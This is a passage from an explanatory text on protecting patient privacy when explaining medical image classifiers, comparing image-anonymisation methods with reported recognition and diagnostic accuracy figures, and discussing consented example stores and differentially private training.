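Altering the images before showing them keeps the explanation visual. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso, 2021) compared three methods on photographs of irises from 115 patients, some with glaucoma. It measured, in percent, how often one network recognized the patient and how often another detected the disease correctly.

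| Images | Original patient recognized | Substitute patient recognized | Glaucoma accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.00 | – | 93.24 |
| Strongest blur | 19.41 | – | 75.59 |
| Average of 12 patients | 0.88 | 15.29 | 77.06 |
| Generated with the identity of another patient with the same diagnosis | 1.76 | 78.35 | 86.56 |
| Average of six such generated images | 2.56 | 14.35 | 86.24 |

About 24% of the images show glaucoma, so always answering "no glaucoma" would be right about 76% of the time. Strong blurring and averaging 12 patients therefore remove nearly all the medical information. The generated images keep more of it, but the network recognizes the substitute patient in 78% of them, so the method exposes that patient instead. Averaging the generated images reduces this problem but blends the signs of disease from several images.

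Montenegro and Cardoso later replaced the patient's identity with an invented one. Their network splits an image into identity features, medical features and everything else, then rebuilds it with synthetic identity features. On chest X-rays, this reduced recognition of the original patient from 77.24% to 10.63%, below the 13.95% rate at which the recognizer matched unaltered images to the wrong patient. Accuracy in detecting fluid around the lungs fell only from 81.73% to 78.41%.

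These results show only that one recognition network failed, and a stronger one might succeed. The altered image may also lose some signs a doctor would look for, even if the diagnosis is still detectable. In a neighbor-based classifier, the altered image may no longer be close to the new patient's image, so the developer would have to remeasure the distance before presenting it as a neighbor.

### Public or consented examples

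A developer can also fill the store only with public examples or examples whose owners have agreed to their use. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since Wang and Sabuncu's classifier did nearly as well with one stored image per class. But if people with rare conditions are less willing to share their records, patients like them will have fewer relevant neighbors.

Restricting the store doesn't protect other people whose records were used to train the network. Adding noise to the gradients during training can protect them. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 4$, about ten points below a network trained without privacy protection. If someone withdraws consent, the developer may have to retrain the network as well as delete the record from the store.
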